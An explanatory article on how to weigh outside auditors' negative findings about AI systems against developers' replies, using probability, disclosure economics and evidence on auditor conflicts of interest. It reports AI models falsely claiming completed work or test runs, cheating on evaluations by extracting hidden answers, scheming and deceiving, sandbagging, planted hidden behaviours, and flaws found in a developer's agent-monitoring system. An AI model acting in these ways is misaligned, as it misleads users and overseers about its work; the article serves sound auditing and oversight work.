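# Weighing third-party auditors' negative findings against a developer's account of its AI system

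## What are a third-party audit, a negative finding and a developer's account?

A third-party audit is an examination of an AI system by a person or organization outside the company that built it. The auditor tests how the system behaves, or checks whether the developer's claims about it are true, and reports the result. A negative finding is a report that the system has a fault, misbehaves or falls short of its developer's claims. If the tests turn up no fault, the report is a clean finding. (Scientists use "negative result" differently, to mean that an experiment found nothing.) The developer's account is the developer's own explanation of what its system did and why, which often differs from the auditor's explanation of a negative finding.

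These disagreements matter most for frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. Their developers keep many details private, some for good reason, so customers, insurers and governments have to rely on what others tell them.

These terms have no settled definitions. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, verification as confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep access to non-public information, but most outside assessments still rely on public information. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research),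 a nonprofit, described its early tests of new models as pilots of informal procedures in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In looser and more common usage, an auditor or evaluator is anyone outside the developer who tests the system or reviews the developer's claims about it.

"Third-party" is also ambiguous. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the conventional scheme, in which a company conducts first-party audits of its own products, a customer or other contractual partner conducts second-party audits, and an ostensibly independent body conducts third-party audits. A consultant paid by the developer can count as a third party under this scheme, although the contract makes the consultant an insider by another common test. Raji and colleagues advise readers to check who chose the auditor, who pays and what the auditor may see, rather than rely on the label.

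### Who tests frontier models

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the result. Some assessors decline. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though developers give it model access and tokens, the units of text by which they meter a model's use. So an evaluator that works without pay may still need the developer's goodwill, and both money and dependence can affect what an auditor reports.

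Governments run their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two bodies don't depend on fees from developers, but they need a developer's consent to examine anything it hasn't released.

Other third parties test systems without asking the developer. Academics, journalists and campaigners have produced some of the best-known findings of bias in commercial algorithms, usually by testing what was publicly accessible. METR also occasionally evaluates a released model without its developer's involvement. Such testers choose their own questions and have no obligations to the developer, but they have little access and face legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party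 Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop where many speakers wanted "safe harbors", legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that security testers have settled rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, while people who find flaws in AI systems improvise.

In the autumn of 2026 the two best-known American developers began to let in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also works on narrower terms with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and with the biosecurity nonprofit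 SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are.

OpenAI followed in November with an agreement with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce studies the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The engagements are short, with four months for Apollo's team of six and six weeks for Transluce, according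 to the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Observation, interpretation and conclusion

In an invented example, an evaluator runs 200 trials of a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands by itself. In each trial, the evaluator tells the agent to fix a fault in a program, make sure that the tests pass, and finish with a report on the testing. In 12 trials, the agent reports that it ran the tests, but the log of its commands shows that it ran none. The evaluator publishes this as a negative finding. The developer replies that the instruction was ambiguous, because the agent could have read the last part as a request to draft the kind of report that usually accompanies a finished change, for an engineer to confirm later.

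The behaviour in this invented case is common. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the most common failures in models then in use included pretending to have completed a task. Apollo reported in its *Scheming research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes "feigns task completion".

The evaluator's report has three parts. The observation is what the system did, here 12 false reports in 200 trials, or 6%. The interpretation is the evaluator's explanation of why, here that the agent misrepresents its work. The conclusion is how much risk follows, perhaps that no firm should let this agent change its software without a person checking. The developer doesn't dispute the observation, only the interpretation. If the developer is right, the conclusion is weaker but still has some support, because customers also write ambiguous instructions and would still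 receive false reports.

Even observation depends on a rule for counting, which somebody has to choose. In June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR scored the cheating runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it scored them as successes, and 71 hours when it excluded them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. If the coding agent ran two tests out of five and wrote that it had run "the tests", an auditor would likewise have to decide whether to count that as a thirteenth case.

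METR also had trouble interpreting its results. It thought that the rate of cheating depended on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks as well as on the model's own tendencies, which is close to what the developer of the coding agent argues. It also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught and shared the incidents, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch something worse. A later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, in METR's view, because it might have learned to hide them. That argument is open to dispute, but it shows how much a judgement of severity depends on assumptions that counting trials can't supply.

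An auditor can change its conclusion about the same observation. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that no attacker could exploit them. OpenAI reported that, after further analysis, CAISI's team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. An auditor may also run no new tests and examine only the reasoning behind a conclusion. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development.

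### The usual forms of a developer's account

*Another version was tested.* Developers save many snapshots of a model during training and often give outsiders an early one. Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before, and it labels the snapshot as early. METR's forerunner at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before release, wrote that nobody could reliably judge the released model's risky abilities until ARC had experimented on the final version. Test conditions can also differ from deployment. When outside cyber tests went wrong in the summer of 2026, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the testers had used reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary deployment. That was accurate, but testers reduce safeguards deliberately, to learn what the model can do without them. The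 reply therefore weakens claims about the product but hardly affects claims about the model's abilities.

*The test was faulty or ambiguous.* Bad tests are common. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous prompts, missing files, unreliable services and unfair scoring, and asks evaluators to report how they checked for them. Auditors sometimes acknowledge such faults themselves. UK AISI said one of the summer's incidents might have happened because it hadn't specified how agents could use the open internet. Faults can also make a system look more capable than it is. Human review of METR's test of GPT-5.4 cut the model's estimated time horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6, because some apparent successes came from shortcuts.

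The coding agent's developer replies this way. Ambiguity readily explains why an agent did not run the tests, but it explains less well why the agent wrote that it had run them, unless the agent really did take the report for a draft. Developers also expect their models to do better than guess. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task is under-specified, and by that standard a test should include unclear instructions.

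*The behaviour was prompted or role-played.* In December 2024 Apollo found that several frontier models could scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend) "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal". A developer can fairly answer that the nudge produced the scheming. That weakens any claim about how often the model schemes in normal use, but not the claim that it is able to scheme. A developer may also reply that the model recognised the scenario as artificial and played along. Developers should use this reply with care, because a model that behaves badly because it thinks it is being tested may also behave well for that reason. OpenAI reported that in one of Apollo's tests, which gave GPT-5.5 a motive to underperform, the model still answered correctly, but 52% of the samples contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

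*The fault has been fixed.* Here the developer accepts the whole finding but says it no longer matters. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, found holes in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators noted that they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word that these flaws were fixed.

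*The facts are right but the standard is wrong.* An audit compares behaviour with some expectation, and the developer may reject the expectation. The maker of the coding agent might say that engineers always rerun tests before they release software, so a 6% rate of false reports does no harm. OpenAI gave this type of answer about its assessment programme in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' complaint that the assessors had much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and OpenAI's response that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. More experiments rarely settle such disputes, because the parties agree about what happened.

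### What each side can see

The usual terms for an auditor's access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took most of them from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only put inputs into a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity inside the network as it runs, and can train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper added the term outside-the-box access for information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

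An evaluator with black-box access to the coding agent can reword the instruction and run another 200 trials, which is very useful. It can't learn much by asking the agent why it reported tests it never ran, since language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced them. It also can't tell whether the false report came from the model or from another component the developer added around it. With white-box access, the evaluator could look for the cause inside the network. Outside-the-box access might be even more useful. The evaluator could learn from training records whether the developer had rewarded reports of passing tests without checking that any tests had run, and from internal results whether the developer's staff had seen the same behaviour under clearer instructions.

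Access has widened since Casper and colleagues wrote. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, developers gave outside auditors black-box access and a few documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Embedded evaluators see more, but developers still set limits. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from METR's team. OpenAI gives its assessors source code, training data and monitoring records for their agreed subjects, but no access to its internal Slack messages. At least Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee OpenAI has not already approved. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, whose report Boise State Public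 Radio carried, that assessors may ask to speak to others.

Even so, the developer nearly always knows more. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic made this point about itself when it compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer does. The developer also has more to lose. It has to decide whether its own product is too dangerous to sell while it competes on speed and market position, which Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest. Admitting a problem can also create legal risk. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". Auditors have their own reputations, future access and beliefs to protect, but a negative finding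 seldom threatens their main business.

In the coding agent case, the evaluator has 200 transcripts. The developer can ask for those, and it also has the training record, its tests of earlier versions and any logs it keeps of customers' use of the agent. The developer's statement that the instruction was ambiguous may rest on all of this or none of it, and an outsider can't tell which from the statement alone.

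## How much should a negative finding change one's mind?

A reader of the coding agent dispute has two hypotheses to weigh. Either the agent has a fault, meaning that it misreports its testing even when its instructions are clear, or it has none and the wording caused the 12 false reports, as the developer believes. Probability theory has a short rule for how far new evidence should move someone from one hypothesis towards the other:

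posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a fault are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is none, so a 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is faulty than if it is sound. Evidence with a ratio above 1 raises the odds of a fault, and evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers them. Even dramatic evidence should leave the odds unchanged if its ratio is 1.

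Describing the evidence correctly is the hard part, because an outsider sees only a report that an auditor decided to publish, not the fault itself. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio therefore have to account for whether the auditor detects something and whether it is then willing to say so in public.

### Two auditors and a thousand systems

Suppose the reader starts with a 20% belief that the agent is faulty, and one of two auditors examines it. The dependent auditor, which needs the developer's fees or goodwill, reports a fault in 50% of the systems that have one and 2% of those that don't. The independent auditor, which has no such tie, reports a fault in 90% of the systems that have one and 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be faulty.

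| | Dependent auditor | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative findings among the 200 faulty systems | 100 | 180 |
| Negative findings among the 800 sound systems | 16 | 80 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative finding | 0.50 / 0.02 = 25 | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 |
| Chance of a fault after a negative finding | 100 of 116, about 86% | 180 of 260, about 69% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean finding | 0.50 / 0.98 ≈ 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11 |
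| Chance of a fault after a clean finding | 100 of 884, about 11% | 20 of 740, about 3% |

These hypothetical rates show how the dependent auditor's negative finding can be stronger evidence than the independent auditor's, while the dependent auditor's clean finding is much weaker evidence.

Suppose the two auditors are equally skilled. In private, each notices 90% of real faults and raises a false alarm about 10% of sound systems. The dependent auditor then publishes five in nine of its real discoveries but only one in five of its false alarms. It might well do so if it expects the developer to dispute every line, because it will recheck its work and drop whatever it can't defend. The few negative findings it publishes have therefore been strictly screened. Its clean findings, however, include 100 faulty systems whose faults it missed or didn't report.

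An auditor's reluctance to publish always weakens its clean findings as evidence, but it strengthens its negative findings only if the auditor drops weak findings more readily than strong ones. If the dependent auditor published five in nine of its real discoveries and also five in nine of its false alarms, its negative finding would have a ratio of 9, the same as the independent auditor's, and its clean finding would still lower the probability only to about 12%. If it withheld its strongest findings because those would hurt the client most, its negative findings would carry less weight than the independent auditor's.

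Some auditors have a stake in finding faults. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares work on scheming by AI systems with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were attached to their animals and stood to become famous if they succeeded, and they read far too much into what they saw. An auditor with similar motives might report a fault 95% of the time when it exists and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If the probability of a fault was 20% beforehand, this auditor's negative finding would raise it only to about 37%, but a clean finding would lower it to about 2%.

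How much a finding should change a reader's mind also depends on where the reader starts. The independent auditor's negative finding moves a reader who starts at 5% to about 32%, and one who starts at 50% to 90%. The developer and the evaluator can therefore both reason correctly from the same report and still disagree. For the coding agent, 20% may be too low a starting point, since OpenAI itself lists pretending to have completed a task among its models' most common failures.

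Experiments with deliberately altered models give some idea of how often audits detect faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty to one country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then had ten guesses to find the behaviour in each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58% with the best extra tool. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22%. If an auditor caught 35.5% of faults and never raised a false alarm, a clean finding would lower a 20% suspicion of a fault only to about 14%. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may do better. Since all 56 models had something to find, the experiment doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

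An auditor's false-alarm rate can be high enough to make a negative finding uninformative. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team at first flagged all three models that were not and missed one of the two that were. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a rate from, and the opposing team had designed the three wrongly flagged models to look suspicious. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that false alarms are rare.

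### What a denial is worth

The same rule applies to the developer's reply. If a developer with a sound agent would always deny the finding and one with a faulty agent would deny it 95% of the time, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. A reader who put the probability of a fault at 69% after the independent auditor's report would then lower it to 68%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, so a routine denial is nearly neutral even when it is true.

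A developer's denial is stronger evidence if the developer would be caught if it were false. The maker of the coding agent could publish a clearer instruction, predict that the false reports will disappear under it, and invite anyone to repeat the 200 trials. Perhaps 60% of developers with sound agents would do this, but only 10% of those with faulty ones, because they would expect to be embarrassed within days. The likelihood ratio is then one sixth, which lowers the reader's probability that the agent is faulty from 69% to about 27% before anyone has repeated a trial.

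Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the same distinction between claims that buyers can check and claims they can't. Patients can check a doctor's medical school, class rank and number of pending malpractice suits, but they can't check the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody knows what "best" means. If checking is free, Grossman reasons, honest sellers will guarantee their statements, so buyers can treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. "Our agent is honest about its work" is also too vague to check. OpenAI's statement that it had patched the holes in its monitoring is better, because it is specific enough for someone with access to verify.

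Grossman also considers products whose quality is hard to describe or check. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. The maker of the coding agent could likewise offer to compensate customers for every false test report. A refusal would be informative, though less so if the firm had other reasons to avoid open-ended liability.

Concessions that could hurt the developer work in a similar way. Suppose the developer writes that the instruction was ambiguous and adds that, during training, it rewarded reports of passing tests without checking that any tests had run. The second statement could lose it customers or help somebody sue. A firm that only wanted to protect its product would leave that out, so readers have good reason to believe it and somewhat more reason to believe the rest of the reply. A developer might concede something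 minor to protect something more important, so a concession should count in proportion to the harm it could do the developer.

### Reading silence

Often the developer says nothing, or answers only part of the finding. Grossman uses boxes of apples to show why a buyer might then assume the worst. A seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100, and may stay silent about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. Likewise, the buyer can infer that a box without a label is empty. Sellers who foresee this disclose everything unless they have nothing good to disclose.

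Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's, the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Economists call this unravelling. By this reasoning, if the coding agent's developer blames the wording, could repeat the trials with better wording in an afternoon, and publishes no such result, readers would infer that the result is unfavourable to the developer.

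That reading depends on conditions that often fail in AI disputes, such as everyone knowing that the developer has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who may not have it. Investors can't be sure what such a manager's silence means. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about tests that sometimes come out inconclusive, where a seller with a bad result keeps quiet and passes for one with no result.

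Suppose a developer publishes a rerun if it went well and says nothing if it went badly or never took place. If there is a 90% chance that the developer ran it, silence is ten times as likely from a developer with a faulty agent as from one with a sound agent, and a 20% suspicion that the agent is faulty rises to about 71%. If the chance is only 50%, silence is twice as likely and the suspicion rises to 33%. Silence would be much stronger evidence of a fault if a contract or law required developers to run certain tests. Without such a requirement, a developer has some reason not to run them.

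Disclosure also has to do the discloser little harm. A count of apples reveals nothing sensitive, but the evidence that would clear a model might reveal training methods, customers' data or an unpatched security hole, so a developer with a sound system may also keep quiet. The assumption that sellers can't lie holds only as far as somebody can check what they publish, and training records are harder to check than a count of apples.

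Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence, and people often aren't. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed their private information only when it was favourable. Receivers were too trusting about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected to gain by withholding information did so.

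### Relying on opposed parties

Even if neither side is impartial, their dispute may bring out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this happens among parties who supply checkable information. They found that a decision-maker who understands the subject, knows what each party wants and draws the right conclusions from omissions may not need competition, because a single interested party will disclose everything. Competition doesn't generally lead a naive or ill-informed decision-maker to the truth, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to show what another wants to hide.

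Most readers of AI audits can't list the tests that a developer might have run, so they don't notice which are missing. They are therefore better off when the evaluator has a reason to look for faults and the developer has a reason to refute them than when both profit from a quick release.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason to use opposed parties, which is that they have more incentive to search for evidence. In the account given in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision-maker hires people to look for arguments for and against a change but can reward them only according to the decision that follows, because decisions are easier to verify than evidence. If a single investigator finds one strong argument on each side, the decision doesn't change, and the investigator earns the same as for finding nothing. An investigator who has found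 one argument therefore has no reason to look for one on the other side. If two investigators are each responsible for one side, both have a reason to keep looking.

An evaluator whose influence depends on changing release decisions faces a similar temptation. Once it has found the 12 false reports, it has little to gain from discovering that better wording removes them. The developer has much to gain from that discovery but nothing to gain from finding a thirteenth false report. If both investigate, they are more likely to find out whether better wording helps and whether there are any further false reports.

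Beniers and colleagues add that it often makes sense for the parties to search for evidence in turn. If both search at once, a discovery by one can remove the other's reason to continue, so the decision-maker has to pay extra to keep both working. If the second party starts only after the first has finished, the decision-maker can base the reward on what evidence is still missing. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower, or yields less evidence if time is short. An evaluator that reports first and a developer that responds afterwards follow this order, but a few weeks of testing before a release leave little time for the developer's response.

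These arguments for advocates also depend on conditions. In the model of Beniers and colleagues, nobody can forge or conceal evidence and each side is equally able to search, but the coding agent's developer holds the training records and the evaluator has only 200 transcripts. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) also shows that when disclosure is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more, so adding parties can leave the decision-maker worse informed.

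A track record makes it somewhat easier to judge how much weight a finding deserves. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner takes advice from a biased advocate over a series of decisions and learns how accurate the advice was, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. Readers can likewise keep count of how often a developer's past explanations, or an evaluator's past alarms, turned out to be right. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends applying this kind of economics to AI evaluations but warns that they may differ in important ways from the cases economists had in mind. One clear difference is that an AI model, unlike goods such as apples, may behave differently when someone examines it.

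### Findings picked from many trials

The likelihood ratio of 9 assumes that the auditor ran one test and would have reported any result. Suppose instead that it tried 20 independent scenarios, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and published the worst result. A sound system would have a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of passing all 20, so about 88% of sound systems would produce something to publish. A faulty system almost certainly would too, which makes the ratio about 1.1 and raises the reader's estimate of the probability of a fault from 20% to only 22%.

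The ape researchers made this mistake without intending to deceive anyone. They wrote down their animals' most impressive behavior, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. As Summerfield and colleagues tell it, the field began to collapse when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. The trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. Summerfield and colleagues find that research on scheming also relies on striking anecdotes, often without control conditions, though they take the risk of scheming seriously.

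Developers also choose which results to publish. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings, and varied the instruction given with each task. For most models, the published score was above the median score across plausible instructions. A developer may be honestly reporting the score from the instruction that worked best during development. In the coding agent dispute, the evaluator might publish results from a wording that gives 6% false reports and the developer results from one that gives none, and both figures could be accurate.

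Milgrom argues that a salesman who can show a buyer only a few of many observations will show the best ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if an auditor wants to raise an alarm, the unpublished scenarios were probably no more alarming than the mildest published one. This inference is useful only to readers who know how many scenarios there were, so an auditor should publish that number and the results of the unremarkable ones.

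An auditor's selection of results matters less for some claims than for others. One well-documented escape shows that a model can break out of a test environment, even if it came after 1,000 failed attempts. But the worst result from 20 scenarios provides very little evidence of how often the coding agent lies to customers.

### Auditors who share a source

If a second independent auditor also reports a fault, the reader may multiply the odds by 9 again, raising the probability from 69% to about 95%, but only if the second auditor's errors are unrelated to the first's. The ratio for the second report is how many times more probable a second alarm is, given the first, if the system is faulty than if it is sound.

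Suppose the second auditor uses the same ambiguous instruction. The second auditor then confirms the first alarm 95% of the time if it was real, and 60% of the time if it was false, because the same wording misleads the second auditor. The second report therefore has a ratio of about 1.6, which raises the reader's probability that the alarm was real from 69% to 78%. If the second auditor only rereads the first one's transcripts with the same scoring program, the ratio is close to 1, and the second report adds very little evidence.

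Sheshadri and colleagues found that a shared source can narrow a search. They gave some of their auditing agents summaries of tests that another automated tool had run on the same model. The agents with summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them. They became better at finding some behaviours and worse at others. They recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without summaries, but recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64, compared with 60 without. Auditors who all started from the same summaries would tend to agree with one another and miss the same faults.

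Clean findings are also weaker evidence when evaluators share blind spots. If a developer gives three evaluators the same early snapshot of a model, all three can test it flawlessly and still miss a fault introduced later in training. Evaluators with different methods and sources of access add more evidence than extra evaluators with the same ones.

### When to act

Whether to release the agent depends on the probability of a fault and on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *R* the loss from releasing a faulty agent and *D* the loss from delaying a sound one. Delay is the better choice when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently when the odds of a fault exceed *D*/*R*. Beniers and colleagues weigh the same two mistakes in their model. They call it "extremism" when a change happens that should not have, and "inertia" when a change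 that should have happened does not.

If a wrong release would be nine times as bad as a wrong delay, the threshold for holding the agent back is odds of one ninth, or a probability of 10%. A reader who starts at 20% should then hold it back before any audit. A clean finding from the dependent auditor lowers the probability to 11%, still slightly too high for a release, but one from the independent auditor lowers it to 3%, which is low enough. If a wrong delay would instead be three times as bad as a wrong release, the threshold is 75%. A negative finding from the dependent auditor raises the probability to 86%, which is enough to stop the release, but one from the independent auditor raises it only to 69%, which isn't.

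The threshold also shows when another test is worth running. After the independent auditor's negative finding, a clean finding from an equally good and truly separate auditor would bring the probability back to 20%. With a threshold of 10%, the agent would stay on hold whatever the second auditor found, so one more such test can't change the decision, although two might.

A delay and a bad release seldom hurt the same people. The developer loses sales and ground to competitors during a delay, while its customers or the public bear much of the harm from a bad release. A developer and an evaluator may therefore agree that the chance of a fault is 20% and still disagree about what to do. Precautions short of a delay are justified at a much lower chance of a fault. If an undetected false report would cost a customer 100 times as much as rerunning the tests, rerunning them is worthwhile whenever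 the chance of a false report is above 1%, well below the 6% that the evaluator observed.

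## How do conflicts of interest change what auditors report?

The example above used invented reporting rates for the dependent and independent auditors. Researchers have measured real rates in a few other fields, where they could repeat an auditor's measurements or compare auditors who worked for different clients.

### How an interest gets into a report

A developer can influence a finding before testing starts by choosing the auditor, even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators look at the coding agent's 12 false reports, and each independently has a 30% chance of judging them too minor to count as a fault. A developer that can sound out all five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one who will issue a clean finding.

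Being paid by the firm they audit also tempts auditors to be lenient. Future fees may matter more than the current one, because a reputation for leniency wins an auditor more work when the audited firms do the hiring. AI developers release several models a year, so an evaluator has many future jobs to lose. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access to unreleased models face a similar pressure.

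Auditors are also tied to developers through their staff. In a forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes of METR wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier AI labs. Staff who might later apply to a developer have a reason not to antagonise it, and those who used to work there may trust their former colleagues too readily. This is a plausible worry, but not a measured effect.

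All these pressures could bias auditors' reports with or without deliberate calculation. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing it. The difference matters for policy because a fine may deter an auditor who knows that a report is false, but not one who believes it.

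### When the audited firm hires and pays

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this system and a reformed version of it in a two-year experiment on 473 plants.

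To check the plants' actual emissions, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places, a procedure they called back-checking. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

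If the engineers' particle readings were right, the auditors reported at most 7 of every 59 breaches, or 12%, far below the 50% assumed for the hypothetical dependent auditor. A clean finding from one of these auditors should have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 59% to about 56%.

The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers did, although a very low reading would have pleased the client. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to auditors writing down figures just under the limit, which cost less than measuring. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. The conflict of interest therefore biased the auditors' judgement and also discouraged measurement, because a plant that wants a predictable result has no reason to pay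 for an accurate one.

For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Auditors at these plants were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once, and they reported fewer passes under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. Pollution from these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

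Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. The experiment tested the reforms as a single package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but it began at every reformed plant at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

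Pollution auditors in Gujarat were cheap, numerous and little known. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, have large reputations to protect, yet payment seems to have influenced them too. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers, and then the gap closed. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

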